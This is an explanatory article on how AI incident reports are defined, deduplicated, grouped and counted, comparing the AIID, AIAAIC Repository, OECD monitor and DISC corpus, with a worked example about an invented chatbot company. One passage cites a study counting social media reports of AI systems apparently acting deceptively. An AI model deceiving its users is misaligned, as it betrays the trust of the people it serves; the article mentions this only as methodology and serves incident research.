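# AI incident reports: severity scoring, duplicate detection, clustering and safety metrics

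## What AI incident reports are and what is done with them

An AI incident report describes an event in which an artificial intelligence system harmed someone or something, or nearly did. It can be a user's complaint about dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, a newspaper article about a robotaxi crash, a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool, or an automatic alert inside the company that runs the model. AI companies, governments, researchers and volunteers collect these reports to learn what goes wrong and prevent it from happening again, much as aviation authorities do. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the AI Incident Database attributes the industry's safety partly to its practice of examining its own failures.

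Collecting AI incident reports is easier than analyzing them, which involves working out which reports describe the same event, how bad each event was, which events share a cause, and whether the totals mean that the systems are getting safer. The answers depend on what was counted as an incident in the first place, and the two best-known definitions differ.

### Reports, incidents, hazards and near misses

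A report is one account of an event. An incident is the event itself, or one continuous episode, and may have dozens of reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue run under the name of the Responsible AI Collaborative, is organized around this distinction. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that "a report is evidence" and describes the numbered incident as the editors' own short summary of what happened. If a second newspaper covers a crash, or a victim sues over it a year later, the editors add a report to the existing incident.

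The other definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states. Experts and officials argued over it for more than 18 months, by the account in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The result, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, treats an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

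- injury or harm to people's health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not.

The AIID defines an incident more briefly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. It calls a hazard an "issue", a category its editors added after reports of dangers that had not caused harm accumulated in their review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives as one example a finding that small changes to a street sign can fool an image classifier. Nobody had yet exploited the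 weakness, so there was no event to record.

The two schemes classify near misses differently. Perset and Aranda place them under hazards, because no harm occurred. The AIID places them under incidents, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm, a condition the OECD's wording doesn't include. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which makes the event a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually isn't one, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

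| Event | OECD definitions | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| A scammer clones a relative's voice and the victim pays | Incident | Incident |
| The same scam, but a bank employee stops the transfer | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down in time | Hazard | Usually not an incident |
| Researchers show that altered street signs fool a classifier | Hazard | Issue |

Even the OECD's own catalogue, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), does not apply the rule consistently. Software compiles the AIM from news articles. In December 2026, it included a case in which a scammer used AI-generated photographs to court an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any money. That is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the AIM's language model labelled it an incident, citing the AI's direct role in the attempt.

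The AIID and the OECD also differ on allegations. The AIID's editors record what public sources allege without trying to verify it. The OECD's definition requires that harm actually resulted, but does not specify who should check. Both definitions leave many practical cases undecided. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by AIID editors who had helped with the intergovernmental work, still found that such high-level definitions leave many details of implementation to the reader.

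Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. They count near misses as incidents. From here on, "incident" includes near misses, and "near miss" has the AIID's narrower sense. The choice affects comparisons of totals, because a company that started counting near misses as incidents would see its incident count rise with no change in its product.

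### Who keeps the records

The companies that run AI models probably hold the fullest records of incidents, and outsiders cannot read them. A company can look up the conversation in which the harm arose, the model version and the safety filters in force at the time. It also knows how many other conversations took place that week, which no outside database records. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that companies need to catalogue accidents and malfunctions to make better products. But he said that safety data also bears on product liability, so a careful register of failures is as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as to the company's engineers. Companies do collaborate on security flaws, which are commercially simpler.

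Internal registers also miss some harms. A company learns of a harm only if somebody complains or a monitor is set up to detect it, and much of the harm occurs outside the company's systems. For example, the operator of a voice-cloning service may see only an ordinary request for audio, while the fraud takes place over the telephone.

The AIID is the most carefully edited of the public catalogues. It began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors review each one. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, and by the end of July its incident numbers had reached 1,618, so an incident has roughly four reports on average. Its coverage depends on what journalists, courts and regulators make public, and on what the editors have time to process. Atherton and McGregor expect the catalogue to over-represent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting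 in English, and to miss harms inside private organisations or in routine administration.

The editors' interests can also affect which incidents are added. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos had led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to take such concentrations as a measure of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also be added years after they happen. One in that batch, a wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition match, dates from June 2021.

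The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope, since it includes disputes in which nobody has pointed to a specific harm. It started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, and is independent of government and industry. It takes submissions from the public, but as of July 2024 AIAAIC reserved its data on impacts for premium members. Its entries are also less detailed in some respects. According to the 2022 poster *Why We Need to Know More*, which compared the fields in each database, the AIID had a beginning and an ending date for an incident, but the AIAAIC Repository had only a year, which is not enough to work out how long an incident lasted.

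The AIM uses software for the work that editors do at the AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of the resulting events relate to AI. A small LLM (large language model, an AI model trained on text) discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Another LLM uses three articles to write the summary and fill in fields such as severity.

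The severity label is assigned once, when the entry is created, so it reflects the first few days of coverage. If a victim dies a month later, the label may well stay the same. The pipeline collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD concedes that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

In early December 2026 the AIM held about 19,660 incidents and hazards, some twelve times the AIID's total from the summer. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the AIM also counts hazards and its software applies that label broadly. For example, the OECD's entries for 5 December include a speech by the head of MI6 about catastrophic AI risks and a warning about human extinction from an investor in Anthropic. Under the AIID's definitions, these would be issues at most.

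People outside the companies compile all three public catalogues. Wei and Heim find that databases such as the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository lack buy-in from industry and government and often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a failure. Most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests addressing these gaps with a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that investigators could follow up, and a channel through which engineers could report failures anonymously.

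### The order of work

Whoever keeps the register, the work runs through roughly the same stages.

The first step is intake, where someone logs the report with its source, its date and the system involved, and decides whether it describes an incident, a hazard or neither. The AIID does not count a chatbot outage as an incident, even if thousands of people complain, unless it had some serious consequence. AIID editors enter a report before attaching it to an incident, and if they can't tell which incident it belongs to, they keep the report and ask for a review. This is a sensible practice for any register, because the evidence is kept even if an editor guesses wrong. If intake staff dismiss a real injury as a product complaint, it will not reach any later stage.

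The next step is deduplication, which joins all reports of one incident into one record. The extra reports are often worth keeping. Wei and Heim cite a US aviation database of collisions with wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. If a duplicate is missed, one event is counted twice, and if reports of two different events are merged, one event and its victims are left out of the count. The AIM missed a duplicate on 4 December 2026, when it listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin below $50,000 as two separate hazards in the United States, headed "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off".

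Once each incident has a single record, reviewers can give it a severity score, which rates how bad the harm was on a stated scale. Many also rate how bad the harm could credibly have been, because a near miss would otherwise always score as harmless. If an incident is scored too low, it falls below the threshold for urgent attention and nobody senior hears about it.

Clustering groups distinct incidents that share a cause. It is easy to confuse with deduplication because both group similar records, but incidents in a cluster are still counted separately. If analysts pick the wrong cause, engineers repair a part that was working and the incidents continue. Unmerged duplicates can also mislead analysts, since five reports of one event can look like five incidents with a shared cause.

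Escalation means passing an incident up to people with the power to act on it, such as senior managers or, where the law requires it, the authorities. It is formally the fifth step, but a report of a death should be escalated as soon as someone at intake has read it, with a provisional score and before it has been assigned to a cluster. If escalation is late, the harm may continue and the legal deadline may pass.

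The last step is to measure the number of incidents, their rate for a given amount of use, their severity and their duration. Earlier mistakes are hard to see at this stage because a missed duplicate adds one to the total, just as a real incident does. These mistakes can carry through to charts of trends, such as those in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses an LLM to label the cause and severity of 1,600 AIID incidents. The team had not yet completed a systematic validation of the labels. Even perfect labels would not change which incidents are in the sample, and the team advises readers to treat the trends as indicative.

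### An invented chatbot provider

The worked example used throughout is a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot and keeps an internal register of incidents. The company and all its figures are invented. It rates severity from level 1, the mildest, to level 5, the most severe. It measures exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, by the number of conversations.

| Invented data | Last quarter | This quarter |
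|---|---:|---:|
| Reports | 90 | 240 |
| Incidents | 45 | 60 |
| Conversations | 20 million | 40 million |
| Incidents at severity 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents at severity 2 | 15 | 18 |
| Incidents at severity 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Incidents at severity 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Incidents at severity 5 | 0 | 1 |

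## Deciding whether two reports describe the same incident

The invented chatbot company ended the quarter with 240 reports and 60 incidents. For each new report, its staff had to decide whether the event was already in the register. Most of these decisions are easy. For example, two complaints from one user about one conversation clearly belong together. The harder decisions need a written rule, because reviewers who rely on their own judgment will get different totals from the same reports.

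### The AIID's rules

In the October 2026 version of the AIID's guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search the catalogue for likely names, places, court cases and distinctive phrases before creating a new incident. If the event is already there, editors add the new report to it, even if the report adds victims or corrects a figure. Lawsuits, recalls, fines and apologies count as later stages of the original event. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a regulator later investigates, and the regulator's notice goes under the same incident.

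Editors still have to read such documents for new events. A recall notice may mention previously unrecorded crashes that need their own incidents.

A separate event can be a variant of an earlier one. McGregor and colleagues, who proposed the term in 2022, imagined a face recognition system at a checkpoint that keeps misidentifying people. Each misidentification is a distinct event, but editors could not write up every one in full. McGregor and colleagues suggested filing the repeats under the first incident with an extended number, such as AIID:50.3 for a variant of incident 50.

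A variant must involve the same system as the original incident, with similar causes and similar harm. If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to link the two as "related incidents", which requires only a meaningful connection such as a shared actor or lawsuit. Editors may record a repeat event as a separate incident if filing it as a variant would obscure a different place, actor or official response.

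A campaign, such as an influence operation with thousands of posts, can be one incident if the same people ran it with the same tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also have its own record if it has a date, victim or consequence that someone might want to look up. For example, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes separate records for Russian disinformation campaigns and for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. When a campaign and one of its events both have records, editors link them and treat neither as a duplicate.

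Keeping separate records for a campaign and the smaller events within it makes incidents easier to find, but a total that includes both kinds of record counts the smaller events twice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI systems that act through tools, gives each campaign one record, however many pieces it has. As a result, a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one deleted database. A company that wants both kinds of record can mark the smaller ones as parts of a campaign and leave them out of the total.

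### The bear repellent case

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 2, with 17 reports, which differ on the victims and the cause.

Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, reported on the day of the incident that a can of bear repellent had fallen off a shelf. A day later, Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, quoted a town spokesman as saying that an automated machine had punctured it. Some of the 17 reports of the incident put the number of workers sent to hospital at 17 or more, others put it at 24, and others give 54 as the number affected. A union president spoke of "80 plus".

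Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. According to Youn, 24 workers went to hospital and medics treated 30 more at the scene, for a total of 54. The date, the warehouse and the can all match, which is enough for a reviewer to treat a report of 24 victims and a report of 54 as the same accident. The incident record should keep both figures and note what each one counts and where it came from.

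The change in the cause is a bigger problem. An editor who had only Morris's account would have rejected it, because a can falling off a shelf is not an AI incident. This is a good reason to keep rejected reports searchable. Later reporting can also undermine the claim that AI was involved, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record when it does. If nothing supports the claim, editors may have to remove the record from the incident collection.

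NBC Philadelphia (2018) reported that the federal workplace safety agency would investigate and might take months. The agency's findings would belong to the same incident. Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018) describes two earlier accidents that would be separate incidents. A robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon facility in Texas in 2015, and someone dropped a can in Indiana earlier in 2018.

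The evidence supports linking the Texas accident as a related incident, but not classifying it as a variant. Wired does not establish that the same kind of machine was involved, and Amazon's spokesperson said only that the root causes of the earlier accidents "were different". According to a worker there, the Indiana accident involved no AI system, so it doesn't belong in an AI register.

### Events without a clear boundary

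Some harms have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors* notes that nobody can say exactly when the faulty components came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID treats the scandal as one incident, though an editor could also argue for one incident per family.

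The AIID's editors date such an episode by its first documented harm. If they can't establish when the harm happened, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, or, as a last resort, an article's publication date. Two records of one long episode can easily have dates a year apart, so dates are weaker evidence for matching than they look. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) built DISC, a research corpus that compares AI incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors. Of the 1,901 incidents they could compare, 865 had no reported start date, so they used the date under which a database had listed the incident.

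A study can document harm to thousands of people without describing what happened to any one of them. Atherton and McGregor class such a study as an issue unless it identifies particular events. Practice has been looser. DISC, for example, includes as an incident a study that found speech recognition systems from five companies had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. DISC labels the researchers as the deployer because they ran the test themselves. The study looks like an issue under the AIID's current rule. If a user later missed an emergency call because of the same weakness, that would be a new incident, and the study would be evidence about its cause.

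One fault can also affect many customers. Suppose the invented company releases a faulty update, and for three hours 12 customers see fragments of other people's conversations. That is one continuous episode with one cause, so it is reasonable to record one incident with 12 affected accounts. If a chatbot instead occasionally invents a drug dose in unrelated conversations over months, those are separate incidents, and the later ones are variants if the system, causes and harm match.

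The line between the two is partly a convention, but it affects the incident count. If the leak is one of the quarter's 60 incidents, counting it once per customer would raise the total to 71, and the increase over last quarter's 45 would be 58% instead of 33%. The company should choose a rule, write it down and record the number of people affected either way.

An attacker may use several models, such as one company's chatbot to write scam messages and another's software to clone voices. If both uses have the same operators, targets and objective, they can be one incident involving two systems. They can't be variants of each other, because the systems differ. This depends on knowing who the attacker is, which is often the least certain fact. Two accounts that send similar messages may belong to one gang, or to a gang and its imitators. Without further evidence, such as shared payment details,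 it is safer to record their activity as separate incidents and link the records.

Each company will usually see only its own part of the operation. Both may correctly log it as one incident, in which case anyone who adds their registers together will count it twice. McGregor and colleagues anticipated this with a numbering scheme in which a prefix identifies the register that issued the number. Companies that exchanged these numbers could at least note that their entries describe the same operation.

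### Missed merges and wrong merges

Missed duplicates can inflate an incident count considerably. Kumar and colleagues found 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records, and removing them left 487. Counting the duplicates would have made their total 24% too high.

The problem grows when researchers combine sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AIM, and notes that one incident may appear in more than one source. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AIM's four-day window probably inflates its own totals.

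Official data has duplicates too. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warns that some of its charts of automated vehicle crashes add up to more than the number of crashes, partly because several companies report the same crash with different details. In 2025 it dropped the requirement for multiple companies to report one crash, except where they have different information. That exception is sensible because it keeps the reports that add information.

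DISC treats a wrong merge as worse than a missed one. It uses a language model to group its records and instructs it to keep them separate when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". A later reader may notice a duplicate in the list, but an incident merged into another incident's record is much harder to find because nobody knows to look for it.

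The two mistakes can also cancel out in the total. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which counts social media reports of AI systems apparently acting deceptively, acknowledges that its method can make both and that its total may be slightly too high or too low. If the invented company missed five merges and made five wrong ones, its register would still show the correct total of 60 incidents, but five incidents would be missing and five would appear twice.

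How sure a reviewer should be before merging depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that two reports describe the same incident, *W* the cost of a wrong merge and *M* the cost of a missed one. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and keeping the reports apart costs *p* × *M*. Merging is therefore better when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong merge is nine times as harmful as a missed duplicate, the reviewer should merge two reports only when more than 90% sure that they describe the same incident. A research archive might reasonably set a threshold like that, because it has time to find duplicates later.

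An emergency queue may need a much lower threshold for merging reports. During the three-hour leak, 12 complaints could arrive within an hour. If intake staff keep them separate, several engineers may investigate the same fault while nobody notices how far it has spread. If a missed merge does three times as much harm as a wrong one, the threshold falls to 25%, and staff should group the complaints when they reasonably suspect a single incident.

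This holds only if someone still reads every report, because one of the 12 complaints might be about a stolen account or mention that someone is in danger. Until staff know more, the group should take the severity of its worst report. A queue that automatically closes suspected duplicates should use the archive's cautious threshold, because a wrong merge there could leave an injured person without a response. Once the emergency is over, reviewers can apply the stricter threshold before they enter the incidents in the permanent register.

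### Rules for an internal register

A company can settle many of these questions at intake, while the facts are still available. Suppose a user complains on Monday that the chatbot recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller. On Thursday a pharmacist complains that an unnamed customer got the same advice. Two weeks later a lawyer writes on behalf of the first user. The lawyer's letter describes the same incident as Monday's complaint. The pharmacist's complaint could be a duplicate or a variant, depending on who the customer was and which version of the chatbot gave the advice.

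| Field to record at intake | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| System and exact version | A product can change a great deal under the same name, so the name alone does not show that two events involved the same system |
| Time of onset, separate from time of report | A late complaint can join the right event |
| Affected account or person | Two complaints about one harm look different from two harmed people |
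| Mechanism, marked as observed or suspected | Reviewers can compare causes without mistaking a first guess for a finding |
| Conversation number, court case or web address | An exact match often settles the question at once |

Some of these fields will stay empty. *Lessons for Editors* warns that even developers may lack the facts, because customers modify the systems they use and logs can be incomplete or destroyed. Kumar and colleagues mark such fields as missing. Companies should do the same, because a guessed version number can produce a false match. If staff cannot identify the pharmacist's customer, they should keep the two incidents separate and link them as possible duplicates.

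Merges should be reversible. The AIID has a tool for merging two entries for the same company, person or product, but editors cannot undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who find a bad merge to stop editing and preserve the affected records, because a repair may require recovering the database. An internal register can avoid this problem by keeping every original report intact and linking reports of the same incident. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) merges the data from confirmed duplicate reports of suspected side effects into a "master case", and a company could build its incident record in the same way.

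Each merge also needs a log entry with the reports involved, the reviewer, the date and the reason. Kumar and colleagues keep a record of every merge decision so that others can check how they reached their total. The log also helps explain why old figures change. If a reviewer finds in January that two incidents from October were the same, October's count falls by one, although the chatbot's safety has not changed.

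## Finding duplicate reports with software

The invented company's 240 reports form 28,680 possible pairs, and the AIID's 6,173 reports form about 19 million. Nobody can read that many, so reviewers search for a name or a phrase, which works only if the earlier report used the same one. Software can compare a new report with every report on file, but it still needs a written rule for what counts as the same incident. In practice, it mainly picks out the few pairs that deserve a closer look.

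Most systems work through roughly these steps:

1. Normalise the text, dates and web addresses, so that trivial differences disappear.
2. Select candidate pairs that might match and ignore the rest.
3. Compute how similar the two reports in each pair are.
4. Judge whether the pair describes one incident.
5. Combine the matching pairs into groups, one per incident.
6. Send the doubtful cases to a person.

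### Preparing reports and selecting candidates

Normalising web addresses catches the easiest duplicates. Newsletters and social networks often add a tracking code to an article's address, so one article can arrive under several addresses. Once software removes the codes, an exact comparison finds the copies. Allmendinger and colleagues began building DISC with exact comparisons, joining records that shared an AIID number or an article address.

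Exact matches can mislead. Some reports of suspected drug side effects cite the number of an earlier report, supposedly about the same case. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, estimated that these links were right only about 76% of the time. Some numbers are so generic that unrelated reports share them, so the team accepted only numbers that began with a country code. They also ignored every date of 1 January, because some organisations used to enter it when they didn't know the month and day. A company's register will have its own placeholder values, such as a default version number, and software should treat them as blanks.

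The next step reduces the number of pairs to compare. Barrett and colleagues compare two reports only if they share a drug and a broad category of side effect. A company could require the same product and a similar date, but it should keep a pair if one of those fields is empty. The pharmacist's complaint about the painkiller dose doesn't say which version of the chatbot gave the advice, so without this exception the software would never compare it with the first user's complaint.

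The filter that selects candidate pairs should be loose, because later steps cannot recover a pair it discards. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, searches for candidates using two different representations of each article, so one search can find a match that the other misses.

### Comparing words and comparing meanings

The older way to compare two texts is to look for shared words. TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency") weights each word in a report by multiplying the number of times it appears there by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of reports in the register and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that is rare in the register therefore counts for more than a common one.

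Suppose a register has 1,000 reports, and two of them read "chatbot doubled painkiller dose" and "chatbot: excessive painkiller dose". With logarithms to base 10, the weights are:

| Word | Reports containing it | Weight in first report | Weight in second report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| chatbot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| painkiller | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| dose | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| doubled | 100 | 1 | – |
| excessive | 100 | – | 1 |

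Cosine similarity compares the two columns of weights. It multiplies them word by word, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each column, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Here that gives

(2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√6 × √6) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

With TF-IDF weights, the result ranges from 0 for texts that share no weighted words to 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

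Suppose a third report reads "chatbot said take eight ibuprofen tablets". It shares only the word "chatbot" with the first, and that word has no weight, so the similarity is 0, even though the two reports could come from the same user about the same conversation.

Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. If embeddings had only two numbers, and the first report's were (0.8, 0.6) and the ibuprofen report's were (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity would be 0.96.

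A complaint from a different user who got the same bad advice a month later might also score 0.96, even though it is a variant rather than a duplicate. Embeddings are good at finding texts about the same kind of event, but an incident register contains many separate events of the same kind. Telling duplicates from variants requires comparing dates, places and account numbers.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) measured how much embeddings help in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*. They had students find every copy of the same source article on the front pages of 973 old US newspapers from a few randomly chosen days. Local editors had cut the stories and the scans were full of errors, so 19% of the matching pairs had no run of ten words in common. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the students' groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance, a method based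 on embeddings scored 91.5. Counting shared runs of words scored 75.0, and hashing, a faster approximation of the same idea, scored 73.7.

The 91.5 came from a model the team had trained on this task. The same kind of model without that training scored about 70, worse than the score from counting shared words. A company that adopts a general-purpose embedding model should test it on its own reports before relying on it.

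Silcock and colleagues also had an easier task, because they were looking for copies of the same article. They counted two reporters' separate stories about one event as different, but in an incident register they are duplicates. Some of the false matches in their test, such as updated versions of a breaking story, would be correct matches in a register.

### Turning pairs into groups

Software can classify two reports as duplicates if their text similarity score exceeds a cut-off. It can also use a classifier trained on past decisions, or an LLM given both texts and a definition of an incident. The classifier and the LLM can use details such as a mismatched date, which may barely affect a similarity score.

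Before using the merging thresholds from the previous section, a company has to convert similarity scores into probabilities by checking a sample, because a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two reports describe the same incident. If reviewers look at 20 pairs with scores near 0.9 and find 14 true duplicates, the probability is around 70%. That is too low to merge reports in the research archive, where the threshold is 90%, but high enough in the emergency queue, where it is 25%.

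The matching pairs then have to become groups, and here a single bad match can do a lot of damage. Suppose report A describes the invented company's three-hour data leak, report C describes the painkiller advice, and report B is a news round-up that covers both. The software matches A with B and B with C:

| Pair | Similarity | Match at a cut-off of 0.6? |
|---|---:|---|
| A and B | 0.7 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.7 | Yes |
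| A and C | 0.1 | No |

Single linkage puts two reports in the same incident if any chain of matches connects them. If report A matches B and B matches C, the software groups A with C even if those two don't match each other. Nine matches can therefore be enough to group ten reports, although ten reports form 45 pairs.

The strictest alternative is complete linkage, which requires every pair in a group to match. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, uses this rule, according to its *Deduplication through vigiMatch*. In the example, B could join A or C, but the three could not form one group. However, complete linkage splits some real incidents into separate groups. A user's two-line complaint and a lawyer's ten-page letter may have too little in common to match, even if a third report matches both.

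As a compromise, Silcock and colleagues use software that looks for groups of articles with many matches among themselves and removes the few matches that link one group to another. This limits the damage from false matches but doesn't make up for a poor measure of similarity. When they ran hashing on 10 million articles, the average group had 11.55 articles, against 6.3 in the hand-labelled data, and they suspect that false matches inflated the groups. With embeddings, the average was 6.41.

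Round-ups are best handled separately. Silcock and colleagues removed news summaries from their data by hand, and the DISC instructions require the LLM to keep round-ups and trend pieces apart from reports of single events. A register can also link a round-up to each incident it covers without merging the incidents.

The last step is human review, and reviewers' time is limited. A sensible queue would contain pairs near the cut-off, proposed merges of two large groups, and matches in which the dates or victims conflict. A queue that is too long can lead to mistakes. Barrett and colleagues report that, in an earlier evaluation, staff at national drug regulators had wrongly dismissed some true duplicates because they were overwhelmed by false alarms.

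### Precision, recall and a correct total

Precision and recall measure how well software finds duplicate reports. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates, and recall is the share of all true duplicate pairs that the software flags.

Suppose reports A, B and C describe one incident, D and E describe a second, and F describes a third. The software groups them as AB, CDE and F.

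| | Groups | Pairs within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | ABC, DE, F | AB, AC, BC, DE |
| Software | AB, CDE, F | AB, CD, CE, DE |
| Correct pairs | | AB, DE |

The software found three incidents, which is the right number. But only two of the four pairs it joined are correct, so its precision is 0.5. It found only two of the four true pairs, so its recall is also 0.5. If C is the report that mentions a hospital stay, the injury is recorded under the wrong incident, and whoever scores the first incident will not know that anyone was hurt.

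Pairwise measures give the software no credit for correctly keeping F separate, because F forms no pairs. Large incidents also dominate the result, as Barrett and colleagues note of their own data. The 17 reports of the bear repellent accident form 136 pairs, while an incident with two reports forms one. A company should also count how many incidents the software reproduced exactly, which is one out of three in the example with F.

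A more common mistake is to judge software by its error rate on pairs that don't match. Suppose each of the invented company's 60 incidents had exactly four reports. Of the 28,680 pairs, 360 would be true matches. Software that finds 90% of the true matches and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs would return 324 correct matches and 283 false ones, a precision of 53%. In a register the size of the AIID, also with four reports per incident, the same software's precision would be about 4%, because the number of unrelated pairs grows much faster than the number of true matches. This is the main reason for filtering candidates first.

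### How the OECD and DISC group reports

The OECD's AIM groups news in two steps. Event Registry first gathers articles into events, and a second step, added in November 2024, compares these events with each other. According to the OECD, software computes an embedding of each new event's summary and retrieves the ten existing events with the most similar summaries. An LLM then assesses whether any of the ten belongs with the new event. If none does, the AIM creates a new entry.

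Retrieving ten candidates keeps the cost low, but the LLM can't find the right event if that event ranks eleventh or lower. Such misses seem most likely for common kinds of incident, such as deepfake investment scams, where ten similar events could easily rank above the right one.

The search for the ten nearest summaries covers everything already in the AIM, so in principle it could also catch articles that arrive after the four-day window. But later articles tend to differ from the first reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that articles about an incident can appear months or years afterwards, as first reports give way to analysis and trend pieces. For example, a summary of a court ruling may have little in common with a summary of the crash that led to it.

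The time limit does not explain every failure, because the two entries about the fall in Bitcoin's price, described earlier, were both dated 4 December 2026. Either the search did not retrieve the first entry when the second arrived, or the LLM judged them to be different events. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall for the model that detected incidents before November 2024. Those figures measure how well the model identified sentences that describe an AI incident, not how well reports were grouped.

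DISC is a research corpus that combines the AIM with the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, so Allmendinger and colleagues could take more time over each decision. Their procedure, after joining records with a shared number or address, is as follows:

- An LLM screens AIM events that neither of the other two databases covers, and drops those without actual harm or without an AI system that contributed to it.
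- Software forms candidate groups from records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries have a TF-IDF cosine similarity of at least 0.2.
- An LLM divides each candidate group into incidents. It cannot merge two records from the AIID or the AIAAIC Repository at this stage, because human editors had already decided to list them separately.
- An LLM examines pairs of those human-edited records with a similarity of at least 0.3, and pairs of groups that the earlier steps may have split by mistake. If it judges a pair to be the same incident, two further runs check the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority of the three decides.

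The cut-off of 0.2 is low, which is appropriate because an LLM will check the filter's results. The 45-day window is longer than the AIM's four days but still short for legal matters. If the AIM records a lawsuit a year after the event, the record will probably stay separate unless it shares an article URL with an earlier one.

The majority vote makes wrong merges less likely but doesn't reduce missed ones, because the extra runs apply only to pairs that the first run judged to be the same. Suppose the LLM is wrong 10% of the time on any pair, and its errors are independent. A wrong merge then happens only if the first run and at least one of the next two are wrong, which lowers the rate from 10% to 1.9%. The rate of missed merges rises slightly, from 10% to 10.9%. This trade-off fits the team's view that wrong merges are worse. The actual benefit is probably smaller, since an LLM that misreads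 a pair once is likely to misread it again.

The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository combined and 6,129 from the AIM. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the LLM's labels, such as the type of risk and the company involved, with a person's on 100 incidents and found close agreement. That comparison did not test whether the LLM had grouped the records correctly, so the margin of error for the total is unknown.

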